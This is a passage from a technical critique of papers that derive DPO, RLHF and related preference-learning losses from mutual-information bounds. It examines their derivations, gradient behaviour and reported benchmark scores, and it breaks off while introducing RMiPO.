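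Both derivations produce familiar losses, but the mutual information they describe is either fixed by the dataset or zero, so neither shows that preference learning increases it.

### From InfoNCE to the DPO loss

Xiao and colleagues start with $I(Y;L\mid X)$, where the label $L$ is 1 for a chosen response and 0 for a rejected one. InfoNCE trains a critic $f$ to distinguish responses paired with the labels they received from responses paired with labels drawn independently of the response.

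They use one pairing of each kind. The true one is the chosen response with label 1. For the mismatched one, they describe a sample from the reference model with an independent label, but their formula contains the rejected response with label 0:

$$-\log\frac{e^{f(y_w,1)}}{e^{f(y_w,1)}+e^{f(y_l,0)}} = -\log\sigma\big(f(y_w,1)-f(y_l,0)\big)$$

The last step, choosing the critic $f=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, gives the DPO loss exactly. Xiao and colleagues conclude that DPO is a special case of maximising conditional mutual information.

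However, a rejected response with label 0 is a true pairing, not a mismatched one, because that is the label it received. Suppose chosen responses are of type a 90% of the time and rejected ones are of type b 90% of the time. As in the earlier example with two contexts, response and label then share 0.368 nats, and InfoNCE with two candidates gives 0.184. If independently drawn rejected responses replace the mismatched pairings, the same formula gives 0.514 nats. This exceeds 0.368, so it isn't a lower bound on the information between response and label.

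The critic is also wrong for the task, because it gives a response the same score whatever its label. Properly mismatched pairs contain the same mix of responses as true pairs, so a critic that ignores the label can't distinguish the two, and its bound is never above zero.

There is a version of the claim that does hold. Shuffle each pair of responses and let $S$ record which position holds the chosen one. DPO trains the model to predict $S$. Before anyone sees the responses, the uncertainty about $S$ is $\log 2$, and the average DPO loss is at least as large as the uncertainty that remains afterwards. So

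$$I(S;Y_1,Y_2\mid X)\;\ge\;\log 2-\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$$

This is the information between the judge's verdict and the pair of responses, and it is what the 0.514 nats measured. The same bound holds for the reward model in RLHF. It also holds for any yes-or-no classifier trained with the usual logarithmic loss on balanced data, such as a spam filter, so it is not specific to alignment.

Training raises the bound on the mutual information between the verdict and the responses, but doesn't change the information itself. If judges agree on the better response 75% of the time for every pair, that information is 0.131 nats. At the start of DPO training, the loss is 0.693 and the bound is zero. A perfect fit lowers the loss to 0.562 and raises the bound to 0.131.

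A developer would not want to raise the mutual information between judges' verdicts and the model's responses. If training succeeded so well that any two answers from the new model were equally good, judges comparing them would choose at random, and the mutual information would be zero.

### From the Donsker–Varadhan bound to RLHF

Lv and colleagues use a formula named after the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan:

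$$I(Y;Z)=\sup_T\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{p(y,z)}[T(y,z)]-\log\mathbb{E}_{p(y)p(z)}\big[e^{T(y,z)}\big]\Big\}$$

Here $T$ is a critic, and sup means the highest value over all critics. The first average is over true pairings of $Y$ and $Z$, and the second is over independent draws of each. The best critic is the pointwise mutual information, and any other critic gives a value no higher than the true mutual information.

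They assume that chosen responses come from one model, $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$, and rejected responses from another, $\pi_{\text{rejection}}$. Both are reweighted versions of the reference model. The stated goal is to maximise the mutual information between $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ and to minimise it between $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{rejection}}$. The derivation then goes as follows:

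1. Write the Donsker–Varadhan formula for $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$.
2. Add the rejected responses to the second average. The logarithm grows, so the bound gets lower.
3. Replace each average with a single sample. This leaves $T_w-\log(e^{T_w}+e^{T_l})$, which equals $\log\sigma(T_w-T_l)$. If $T$ is the reward, this is the objective for fitting a reward model.
4. For DPO, choose $T=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{chosen}})$, then replace $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
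5. For the second stage of RLHF, put the same critic into the formula from step 1. After some approximations, this gives the critic's average score minus $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

### What the two models share

Mutual information requires two variables with a joint distribution, and a model is only a distribution over responses. If $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ answer the same prompt independently, their answers share no information once you know the prompt, even if the two models are identical. Similarly, seeing how one fair coin lands doesn't help you guess how another will land, even though both have the same distribution.

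If you don't know the prompt, the model's answers share information with those from $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$, because both depend on the prompt. But a model that gives a different wrong answer to each prompt could share just as much information with $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ as one that gives the right answers.

In their appendix, Lv and colleagues specify a joint distribution over a prompt from the dataset and a response from $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$, so it does not involve the responses of $\pi_\theta$. Their best critic is $\log(\pi_{\text{chosen}}/\bar\pi)$, where $\bar\pi$ is an equal mixture of the chosen and rejected models. No response can be more than twice as likely under $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ as under the mixture, so this critic is at most $\log 2$. Step 2 then subtracts $\log 2$. The final lower bound on the mutual information is therefore zero or negative, and such a bound holds for any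 two variables.

Step 5 has a similar problem. In the original formula, the second average is over responses from $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$. With the critic $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{chosen}})$, that average is the sum of $\pi_{\text{chosen}}\times(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{chosen}})$ over all responses, which is 1, and its logarithm is zero. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{chosen}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{chosen}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

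The model maximises this by copying $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, with no reward and no penalty for moving away from the reference model. Lv and colleagues get the RLHF penalty by averaging over responses from $\pi_\theta$ instead of $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ and moving the logarithm inside the average. They bound the error from moving the logarithm, but not the error from switching to responses from $\pi_\theta$. Their reward term also differs from RLHF's because it scores the chosen responses rather than the model's own.

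### Replacing the chosen model with the reference model

The DPO derivation depends on swapping $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in step 4. Lv and colleagues justify this by writing $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ as the reference model multiplied by $e^{\alpha r}$ and normalised, where $\alpha$ sets how strongly it favours high rewards. They then replace the reward $r$ with DPO's implicit reward, which gives

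$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{chosen}}}=(1-\alpha\beta)\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\log Z(x)\right]$$

They treat the two critics as proportional without addressing the cases where the factor $1-\alpha\beta$ is zero or negative. If $\alpha\beta=1$, the chosen model is exactly the one RLHF would produce, and the critic is zero for every response. If $\alpha\beta>1$, the sign flips, and training would make chosen responses less likely relative to rejected ones.

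They also use the same factor for the rejected response. This is valid only if $\pi_{\text{rejection}}$ is reweighted in the same way as $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$, which would make the two models identical. If the rejected model is instead weighted towards low rewards, with $-\alpha$ in place of $\alpha$, its factor is $1+\alpha\beta$. The chosen and rejected terms then have different coefficients, whereas DPO uses one $\beta$ for both.

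The claim that holds up from both papers is an identity between loss functions. InfoNCE with two candidates has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, and using DPO's implicit rewards as its scores gives DPO, regardless of which variables those scores are meant to describe.

This is still useful for designing new methods, because replacing InfoNCE with another estimator gives a new loss. Xiao and colleagues did this with InfoPO, and Lv and colleagues with Mutual Information Optimisation (MIO). MIPO uses the same identity, but its rejected responses do come from the model's average output, so its implicit reward has a meaning in terms of information.

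### MI-DPO and the opposite sign

Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, treat mutual information as a cost. Their method, mutual information DPO (MI-DPO), replaces the reference model with a prior $\zeta(y)$, a distribution over responses that doesn't depend on the prompt and that training can adjust. Written with $\beta$ as the size of the penalty, as in RLHF, the objective is

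$$\max_{\pi,\,\zeta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\zeta(y))\big]$$

The average penalty splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\zeta(y))\big]=I(X;Y)+\mathrm{KL}(p(y)\,\|\,\zeta(y))$$

Here $p(y)$ is the trained model's average response distribution. The last term is zero when $\zeta$ equals $p$, so $p$ is the best prior, and with it the objective becomes the reward minus $\beta\, I(X;Y)$. MI-DPO therefore penalises the mutual information between prompt and response, which MIPO rewards.

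In an example with two equally likely contexts and two responses, the reward is 1 if the response matches the context and 0 otherwise. At $\beta=1$, the best model matches 73% of the time, and the mutual information between response and context is 0.111 nats. At $\beta=0.1$, it matches almost always, and the mutual information is close to its maximum of 0.693 nats. But if both responses earn the same reward in both contexts, the best model ignores the context, so any difference that the starting model showed between contexts disappears. MIPO would amplify that difference.

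Tutunov and colleagues compare the model to a communication channel with limited capacity, which should carry only the information about the prompt that earns reward. If Oyama and colleagues' averages of 38 to 112 nats per response are a fair guide for chat assistants, a specific answer at $\beta=0.1$ would incur a penalty of about 4 to 11 units of reward. Judges would have to prefer it to a generic answer about 98% of the time to offset even the smaller penalty.

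Tutunov and colleagues also show that eight preference methods, including DPO, fit their loss with a suitable choice of $\zeta$. But DPO requires $\zeta=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which depends on the prompt. If the prior can depend on the prompt, the best prior is the trained model itself and the penalty is zero, so the connection to mutual information is lost. Some of the other choices of $\zeta$ contain the model being trained, and the choice for SimPO also depends on whether the response won its comparison. Because $\zeta$ can vary this much, it is not very informative that eight methods fit one formula.

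Tutunov and colleagues prove that adjusting the prior and the model together gives a loss at least as low as any fixed prior does. The same is true of adding any other adjustable part. An adjustable prior may be harmful, because it can lower the loss by making rejected responses more likely and chosen ones less likely under the prior, while the language model stays the same. They ran no experiments, so nobody knows how much this matters in practice.

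### Can RLHF add reasoning ability?

Lv and colleagues also conclude from their framework that RLHF can only amplify reasoning that the base model already has. They define a model as having the capacity to answer a question if it gives the correct answer a nonzero probability. The chosen model is a reweighted version of the reference model, so an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero.

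The argument doesn't need mutual information, because it follows from the standard RLHF solution. It also applies in almost no cases, because language models compute token probabilities with a softmax function, which gives every token, and therefore every string, a probability above zero. Under this definition, even a network with random weights would have the capacity to answer every question.

The size of the probability matters far more. Suppose the correct answer has a reward of 1, every other answer has a reward of 0, and $\beta=0.1$. The RLHF solution multiplies the odds of the correct answer by 22,026. An answer that starts at a probability of one in 10,000 would rise to 69%, while one that starts at one in 10 billion would reach only about 2 in a million, although both count as existing capacities.

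A revision of *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, written for the ICLR 2026 conference, replaces the corollary with two theorems about how strongly the Donsker–Varadhan objective pushes up the probability of a particular response. According to the first theorem, the push is zero if the reference model gives the response zero probability. The revision acknowledges that real networks never give a response zero probability and responds with the second theorem, which limits the push to a multiple of the response's current probability. But the proof of the second theorem still assumes that the reference model gives the response zero probability, so it does not answer the objection.

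DPO is a counterexample if the response is in the training data. The model never has to produce the response itself, and at the start of training, the gradient of the loss with respect to the log probability of a chosen response has size $\beta/2$, however unlikely the response is.

### Evidence from training on checkable answers

Lv and colleagues say their corollary explains the finding in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). That study tested reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, rather than RLHF. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

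Models trained this way did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k=128$. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 that the base model had solved.

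A simple case shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each problem on 1% of attempts, so its pass@128 is 72%. After training, it always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. Accuracy on one attempt rises from 1% to 50%, but pass@128 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution if $k$ were extremely large. Their claim is about realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024, so experiments can refute it, unlike the corollary.

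Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found much the same with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. They attribute the limit to sampling, because GRPO rewards attempts only relative to one another, so a problem on which every attempt fails provides no training signal.

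To fix this, they added worked solutions from a teacher model for 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, then continued with reinforcement learning. Three rounds of this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. This took very little outside help, though the new strategies did come from the teacher model.

In other experiments, models gained new abilities without seeing a teacher's solutions to the hard problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained models on families of tasks that the base model never solved in its sampled attempts. Training began with rewards for partial progress and later switched to pass-or-fail rewards, and the models went suddenly from failing the tasks to mastering them. What they learned transferred well to recombinations of familiar tasks but not to tasks that needed a different kind of strategy.

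*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number using arithmetic. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to use the pattern A/B+C and its longer variants, even though all of them were removed from the training data. The base model could write such expressions, but it very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the budget.

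The model's prior knowledge seems to matter a great deal. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning could combine skills into new ones if supervised fine-tuning had first taught each skill separately. But *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports a failure from a similar starting point. After fine-tuning on depth-1 programs only, four configurations of GRPO solved at most 1% of depth-2 tasks, which require combining operations, in 64 attempts. Sampling 512 programs for each of 500 such tasks produced no correct ones. In separate runs, rewards for partly correct programs didn't help either, which conflicts with the success of detailed rewards in *RL Grokking Recipe*. The tasks and training recipes differ too much to say why the results conflict.

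Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves small steps the model can already sometimes perform, and that these steps then combine into solutions the base model lacked. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will succeed about once in 10 billion attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, it will succeed 35% of the time. The base model gave that solution a non-zero probability, so under Lv and colleagues' definition it isn't new, but a user would probably say the model had learned to solve the problem.

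The RLHF solution doesn't capture this effect because it treats every prompt separately. The experiments also used fairly small models, so they don't show a limit on what reinforcement learning can do at a larger scale.

None of these results shows that preference labels limit what a model can learn. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, can extend the range of problems it solves. Preference datasets often contain solutions from stronger models. Lv and colleagues' experiments used UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored answers from various open and commercial models and the highest-scoring answer became the chosen response. Many of those answers came from models other than the one being trained, so the training data doesn't fit the corollary's assumption that chosen responses come from a reweighted reference model.

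## Does a different information estimator make preference training better?

DPO often makes the chosen response less likely along with the rejected one. Xiao et al. and Lv et al. both changed the estimator to try to fix this known side effect.

This could be harmful because the lost probability moves to other text, possibly text that no judge has seen. Mathematics looks especially vulnerable, since one token can separate a correct solution from a wrong one. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced a widely used variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference model, gives the example of changing "2 + 2 = 4" to "2 + 2 = 5".

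### How both probabilities can fall

A step of DPO training moves the model's parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. For a small step, the log probability of the chosen response changes in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l$$

The chosen response's log probability falls if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is sufficiently longer. Responses that share many tokens tend to have similar gradients. Suppose the chosen response's gradient has length 1, the rejected one's has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The chosen response's log probability then changes by $1 - 1.6 = -0.6$ units and the rejected one's by $1.6 - 4 = -2.4$. Both responses become less likely, but the gap between them grows by 1.8 units, so the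 loss improves.

The rejected response's gradient is often larger than the chosen one's, because unlikely text has larger gradients. When a model chooses between two tokens, the gradient of a token's log probability with respect to the model's output scores has length $\sqrt2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. The length is 0.014 when $p$ is 99% and 1.40 when $p$ is 1%. As training makes the rejected response less likely, its gradient grows and can also lower the chosen response's probability.

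Drawing on *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) and *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025), Xiao and colleagues and Lv and colleagues make the stronger claim that the gradient on the rejected response grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. This is true of the derivative with respect to the probability, because it contains a factor of $1/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. But training changes parameters, and a given change in parameters moves a tiny probability by a proportionally tiny amount, which cancels that factor. DPO gives the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses equal weight throughout training, and the imbalance comes from the different lengths of their gradients.

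Lv and colleagues reproduced the joint fall in a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. With DPO, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses fell together once the rejected response's probability was very small, which didn't happen with their own loss.

### InfoPO and the NWJ bound

Xiao and colleagues' method, InfoPO, uses a bound named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (NWJ). It follows from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, because $\log z$ is never more than $z-1$:

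$$I \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\big[e^{f}\big] + 1$$

The best critic $f$ is again the pointwise mutual information, but the NWJ bound also fixes the critic's absolute level. In the example with two contexts, the best critic gives the correct 0.368 nats. Adding 1 to every score would leave the InfoNCE and Donsker–Varadhan values unchanged but lower the NWJ value to −0.350.

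InfoPO uses chosen responses for the first average and rejected responses for the second, with $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the critic. Leaving out terms that training can't change, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoPO}} = -\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoPO}} = -g_w + \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\,g_l$$

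The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response, with a constant weight. The weight on the rejected response is its current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. Once that response is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, training pushes it down a tenth as hard.

In the example with gradients of lengths 1 and 2, the chosen response would become less likely at first, as with DPO, then start to recover once the rejected response had fallen below 62.5% of its original probability. This fits Xiao and colleagues' training curves, where InfoPO's chosen responses decline less than DPO's. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that InfoPO "prevents" the decline.

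The experiments differ importantly from the formula because Xiao and colleagues replaced a response's log probability with its average per token, to avoid favouring long answers. If each token in a 200-token rejected response is 1% less likely than under the reference model, the whole response is only 13% as likely as it was under that model. But if they averaged the reference model's log probabilities too, the weight on the rejected response would be 0.99, so it would barely fall.

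### MIO and the Jensen–Shannon bound

Mutual Information Optimisation (MIO), from Lv and colleagues, uses a yes-or-no classifier to tell true pairings from mismatched ones. Its objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[\log\sigma(T)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[\log\sigma(-T)]$$

The best critic $T$ is again the pointwise mutual information, but the objective's value measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between true and mismatched pairings, which is a different measure of dependence. This value is −1.386 when the variables are independent, −1.183 in the example with two contexts, and never above zero. It generally rises with dependence, but you can't read it as mutual information in nats.

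MIO treats chosen responses as the true pairings and an equal mixture of chosen and rejected responses as the mismatched ones. Writing $u_w$ and $u_l$ for DPO's implicit rewards, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MIO}} = \log(1+e^{-u_w}) + \tfrac12\log(1+e^{u_w}) + \tfrac12\log(1+e^{u_l})$$

Its gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{MIO}} = \beta\left(\tfrac32\sigma(u_w)-1\right)g_w + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\sigma(u_l)\,g_l$$

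The chosen response appears in two terms that pull in opposite directions. They balance when $\sigma(u_w) = 2/3$, so that $e^{u_w} = 2$ and

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} = 2^{1/\beta}$$

Beyond this ratio, the loss lowers the probability of the chosen response. With $\beta = 1$, MIO stops raising that probability once it is twice what it was under the reference model. The limit is 1,024 times with $\beta = 0.1$ and about $10^{30}$ times with $\beta = 0.01$. Lv and colleagues present this limit as protection against overfitting, but they also average log probabilities over tokens. If they do this for both models, then at $\beta = 1$ the limit applies only when the average token has doubled in probability, which is impossible if the reference model already gave the tokens an average probability above one half.

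Chen, He and colleagues (2024) had already derived this loss for preference pairs in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, by having a classifier guess which of two models wrote a response. They called the method NCA, and also attributed the falling probabilities to DPO's focus on relative rather than absolute rewards. Lv and colleagues cite this paper and use NCA as a baseline, but don't mention that the two formulas are the same.

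### How hard each loss pushes

The table shows the weights on the two log probabilities at $\beta = 1$. The first number is how strongly training raises the log probability of the chosen response, and the second is how strongly it lowers that of the rejected one.

| Probabilities relative to the reference model | DPO | InfoPO | MIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both unchanged | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1 / 1 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
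| Chosen unchanged, rejected a tenth as likely | 0.09 / 0.09 | 1 / 0.10 | 0.25 / 0.05 |
| Both a tenth as likely | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1 / 0.10 | 0.86 / 0.05 |

At the start of training, the gradients of all three losses point in the same direction and differ only in size. Their directions begin to differ as the probabilities change. If both responses become less likely, DPO still pushes on them equally, while the other two losses mainly push the chosen response's probability back up. This is a good reason to expect those two losses to limit the drop, whether or not they estimate mutual information.

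### Bias and variance

An estimator is biased if its average differs from the true value, and it has high variance if its estimates change a lot from sample to sample. With the best critic, the NWJ bound is unbiased, but its exponential term gives it very high variance when the mutual information is high.

Suppose each of $n$ equally likely contexts always produces its own distinct response. The mutual information is then $\ln n$. For a randomly mismatched pair, $e^f$ equals $n$ with probability $1/n$ and is otherwise zero, so its average is 1 and its variance is $n-1$. At 10 nats, about one random pair in 22,000 contributes the entire average, and a smaller sample will usually miss it. InfoNCE has much less variance, but its ceiling of $\log K$ biases it downwards. The Jensen–Shannon objective is less noisy because its penalty on a high-scoring mismatched pair grows roughly in proportion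 to the score instead of exponentially.

The two papers diagnose opposite problems in DPO based on these properties. Xiao and colleagues identify DPO with InfoNCE, a low-variance, high-bias estimator, and replace it with one that has high variance and low bias. Lv and colleagues identify DPO with the Donsker–Varadhan bound, which they describe as having high variance, and replace it with a lower-variance one. If the choice of estimator explained the results, the two methods would be fixing opposite problems in the same loss.

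Neither diagnosis applies well to training a language model, because the critic is built from the model's own probabilities and starts at zero for every response. DPO's weights cannot exceed $\beta$. In InfoPO, the exponential term starts at 1 and normally falls, so the rare, very large values that make NWJ noisy arise only if a rejected response becomes much more likely.

To compare variance, Lv and colleagues estimated the mutual information between two correlated Gaussian variables, using one mismatched sample at a time. The Jensen–Shannon estimator was not consistently more accurate, but its gradients in a three-layer network varied much less. This experiment tested the general estimators, not DPO and MIO on preference pairs.

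### What InfoPO's negative term does

InfoPO's derivation assumes that the rejected responses come from the reference model. Under that assumption, the average of the negative term is

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = 1$$

For example, suppose the reference model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%, and the trained model gives them 40% and 60% of the time. The ratios are 0.5 and 3, and their average under the reference model is $0.8\times0.5 + 0.2\times3 = 1$. The average would be 1 for any other trained model too, so the negative term would add noise to each step but have no effect on average, leaving only supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

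This conflicts with Xiao and colleagues' theorem that InfoPO minimises the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{chosen}})$. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{chosen}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. Both are zero when the model reproduces the distribution of chosen responses exactly. When it can't, minimising the forward divergence tends to make the model cover every kind of chosen response, while minimising the reverse divergence tends to concentrate it on a few. The proof starts from the reverse divergence, then replaces it with the NWJ estimate of a probability ratio and puts the trained model into that ratio. The resulting loss has the same ideal solution as the reverse divergence, but minimising one is not the same as minimising the other.

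*On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025), which shares its first author with InfoPO, proposes a family of losses called direct imitation learning (DIL), one of which is the same as InfoPO's loss apart from a constant. The paper argues that supervised fine-tuning does worse than RLHF because it minimises the forward divergence, which InfoPO would also do under its own assumption. It also gives a more practical reason for using rejected responses as samples from the reference model, since the goal is to make those responses less likely. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026) builds on DIL but still states the original assumption.

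The negative term works in practice because the assumption is false. Rejected responses are worse than average, so the term penalises features that are more common in them than in the reference model's output.

Suppose half of the reference model's answers are good and half are bad, and a judge picks the better of two samples. A quarter of the pairs contain two bad answers, so 75% of chosen responses are good. With unlimited data, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses would produce good answers 75% of the time, and InfoPO 87%. DPO would approach 100% at any value of $\beta$, because the judge never prefers a bad answer to a good one. MIO would reach 75% with $\beta=1$, but more than 99.9% with $\beta=0.1$. InfoPO's negative term therefore improves on supervised fine-tuning, but leaves the model closer to the reference model than DPO would.

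### InfoPO's scores

Xiao and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B for one pass over UltraFeedback. InfoPO scored best in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. They highlight a relative gain of more than 12% with Mistral on MATH, a set of competition problems, where InfoPO scored 2.79% and the best baseline scored 2.49%.

The cases where InfoPO trailed other methods were also with Mistral. On GSM8K, it scored 32.1%, behind SLiC at 33.7% and CPO at 33.1%. Both of those methods combine a comparison of the chosen and rejected responses with a supervised loss on the chosen one. InfoPO was also slightly behind SimPO on ARC. With Llama, it had the highest GSM8K score at 49.1%, just ahead of SLiC's 48.8%.

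The GSM8K scores of five baselines in InfoPO's comparison match those in *SimPO* to two decimal places for both Mistral and Llama, so they probably come from the same trained models. *SimPO* also includes two strong methods that InfoPO's comparison omits. KTO, which learns from responses labelled individually as good or bad, scored 38.5% with Mistral. ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning with a penalty on the rejected response, scored 42.2% with Mistral and 50.0% with Llama, higher than InfoPO with both models.

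These scores support the idea behind InfoPO. Mistral started at 28.1% on GSM8K. DPO, SimPO and IPO, which use only the gap between two responses, all lowered the score, while SLiC, CPO, KTO, ORPO and InfoPO raised it. With Llama the pattern was the same, except that KTO also lowered the score. But most of the methods that raised the score have no connection with mutual information. They share a term that deals with the chosen response on its own.

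In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues had instruction-tuned models write five answers to each prompt, and a scoring model picked the best and worst as the training pair. With Mistral, they report GSM8K scores of 40.9% for InfoPO and 35.25% for DPO. The DPO figure seems to be an error, because it is identical to the one they report for the SimPO method, and the paper *SimPO* reports 40.3% for DPO. Mistral scored 40.5% before preference training. With Llama, InfoPO scored 69.8%, compared with 68.7% before preference training and 49.8% for DPO. InfoPO clearly avoided the large drop that DPO caused in Llama, but there is little sign that it improved either model's mathematics.

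InfoPO also did well outside mathematics. A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with it won 60.1% of comparisons with the preferred summaries in TL;DR and 64.9% with the preferred replies in Anthropic's dialogue data, with GPT-4 as the judge. DPO won 57.6% and 59.4%. CPO came within 1.5 percentage points of InfoPO on both.

### MIO's scores

Lv and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and tested it on eight sets of mathematics and reasoning questions. They report that MIO came first on five and second on two. It beat the runner-up by at most 0.14 percentage points on each of the five, so these wins are effectively ties.

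On AQuA-RAT, a test of 254 algebra problems, MIO scores 24.83% and ORPO scores 24.80%. One more correct answer would add 0.39 points, which is more than the gap between them, and 24.83% doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers.

The scores on the Hendrycks MATH test range from 0.04% to 0.21%, or roughly two to ten correct answers out of 5,000. The starting model scored 0.14% on this test but 2.72% on a subset of its hardest problems. This suggests that the scoring program marked most correct answers as wrong, so these scores can't be used to compare the methods.

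On GSM8K, MIO scored 40.2%, behind KTO's 41.8% and just ahead of SLiC's 39.7%. NCA, which has the same formula as MIO, scored 37.7%. This 2.5-point difference must come from the choice of $\beta$, other settings, implementation or chance, and it is larger than the gap between MIO and either KTO or SLiC. On AQuA-RAT, MIO and NCA differ by more than six points. The NCA paper had reported a clear advantage over DPO in mathematics and coding, but here NCA beat DPO by only 1.2 points on GSM8K and did slightly worse than DPO on the hardest MATH problems.

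### Why DPO's scores differ so much

The two sets of experiments used the same base model and preference dataset, yet their GSM8K scores disagree widely:

| Method | *SimPO* and Xiao and colleagues | Lv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28.1% | 32.3% |
| DPO | 21.8% | 36.5% |
| IPO | 27.1% | 3.7% |
| SimPO | 22.2% | 39.2% |
| SLiC | 33.7% | 39.7% |
| KTO | 38.5% | 41.8% |
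| ORPO | 42.2% | 36.4% |

Scoring probably explains part of the difference. Lv and colleagues used a setting that finds the final number in an answer whatever its format. The other experiments followed the leaderboard procedure, which requires the number to be in a particular format and so can mark a correct answer wrong if the model writes it conversationally.

But the starting models differ by only 4 points, while the DPO models differ by 15. Scoring could explain the rest only if DPO mostly changed how the model presents its answers. *SimPO* suggests mismatched chat templates, training data and settings as possible reasons for the drops on GSM8K. Lv and colleagues also did their own supervised fine-tuning and searched higher learning rates, and they give the batch size as both 128 and 384. The published setups therefore don't show what caused the gap. Scoring one DPO model by both rules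 would show how much of it comes from answer format.

The disagreement matters because falling mathematics scores are a main argument for replacing DPO. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, DPO raised GSM8K from 32.3% to 36.5% even though the chosen responses became less likely. DIL, which was designed to keep chosen responses likely, scored 28.4% in their test, below the starting model. Keeping chosen responses likely may help in some setups, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for better mathematics scores.

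### RMiPO and margins for each pair

Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, use mutual information to decide how hard to train on each pair. Their method, RMiPO, builds on SimPO, whose loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta R - \gamma), \qquad \Delta R = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

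Here $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen response should win. SimPO uses one margin for every pair, and developers have to tune it. RMiPO calculates a margin from the difference in pointwise mutual information between the two responses:

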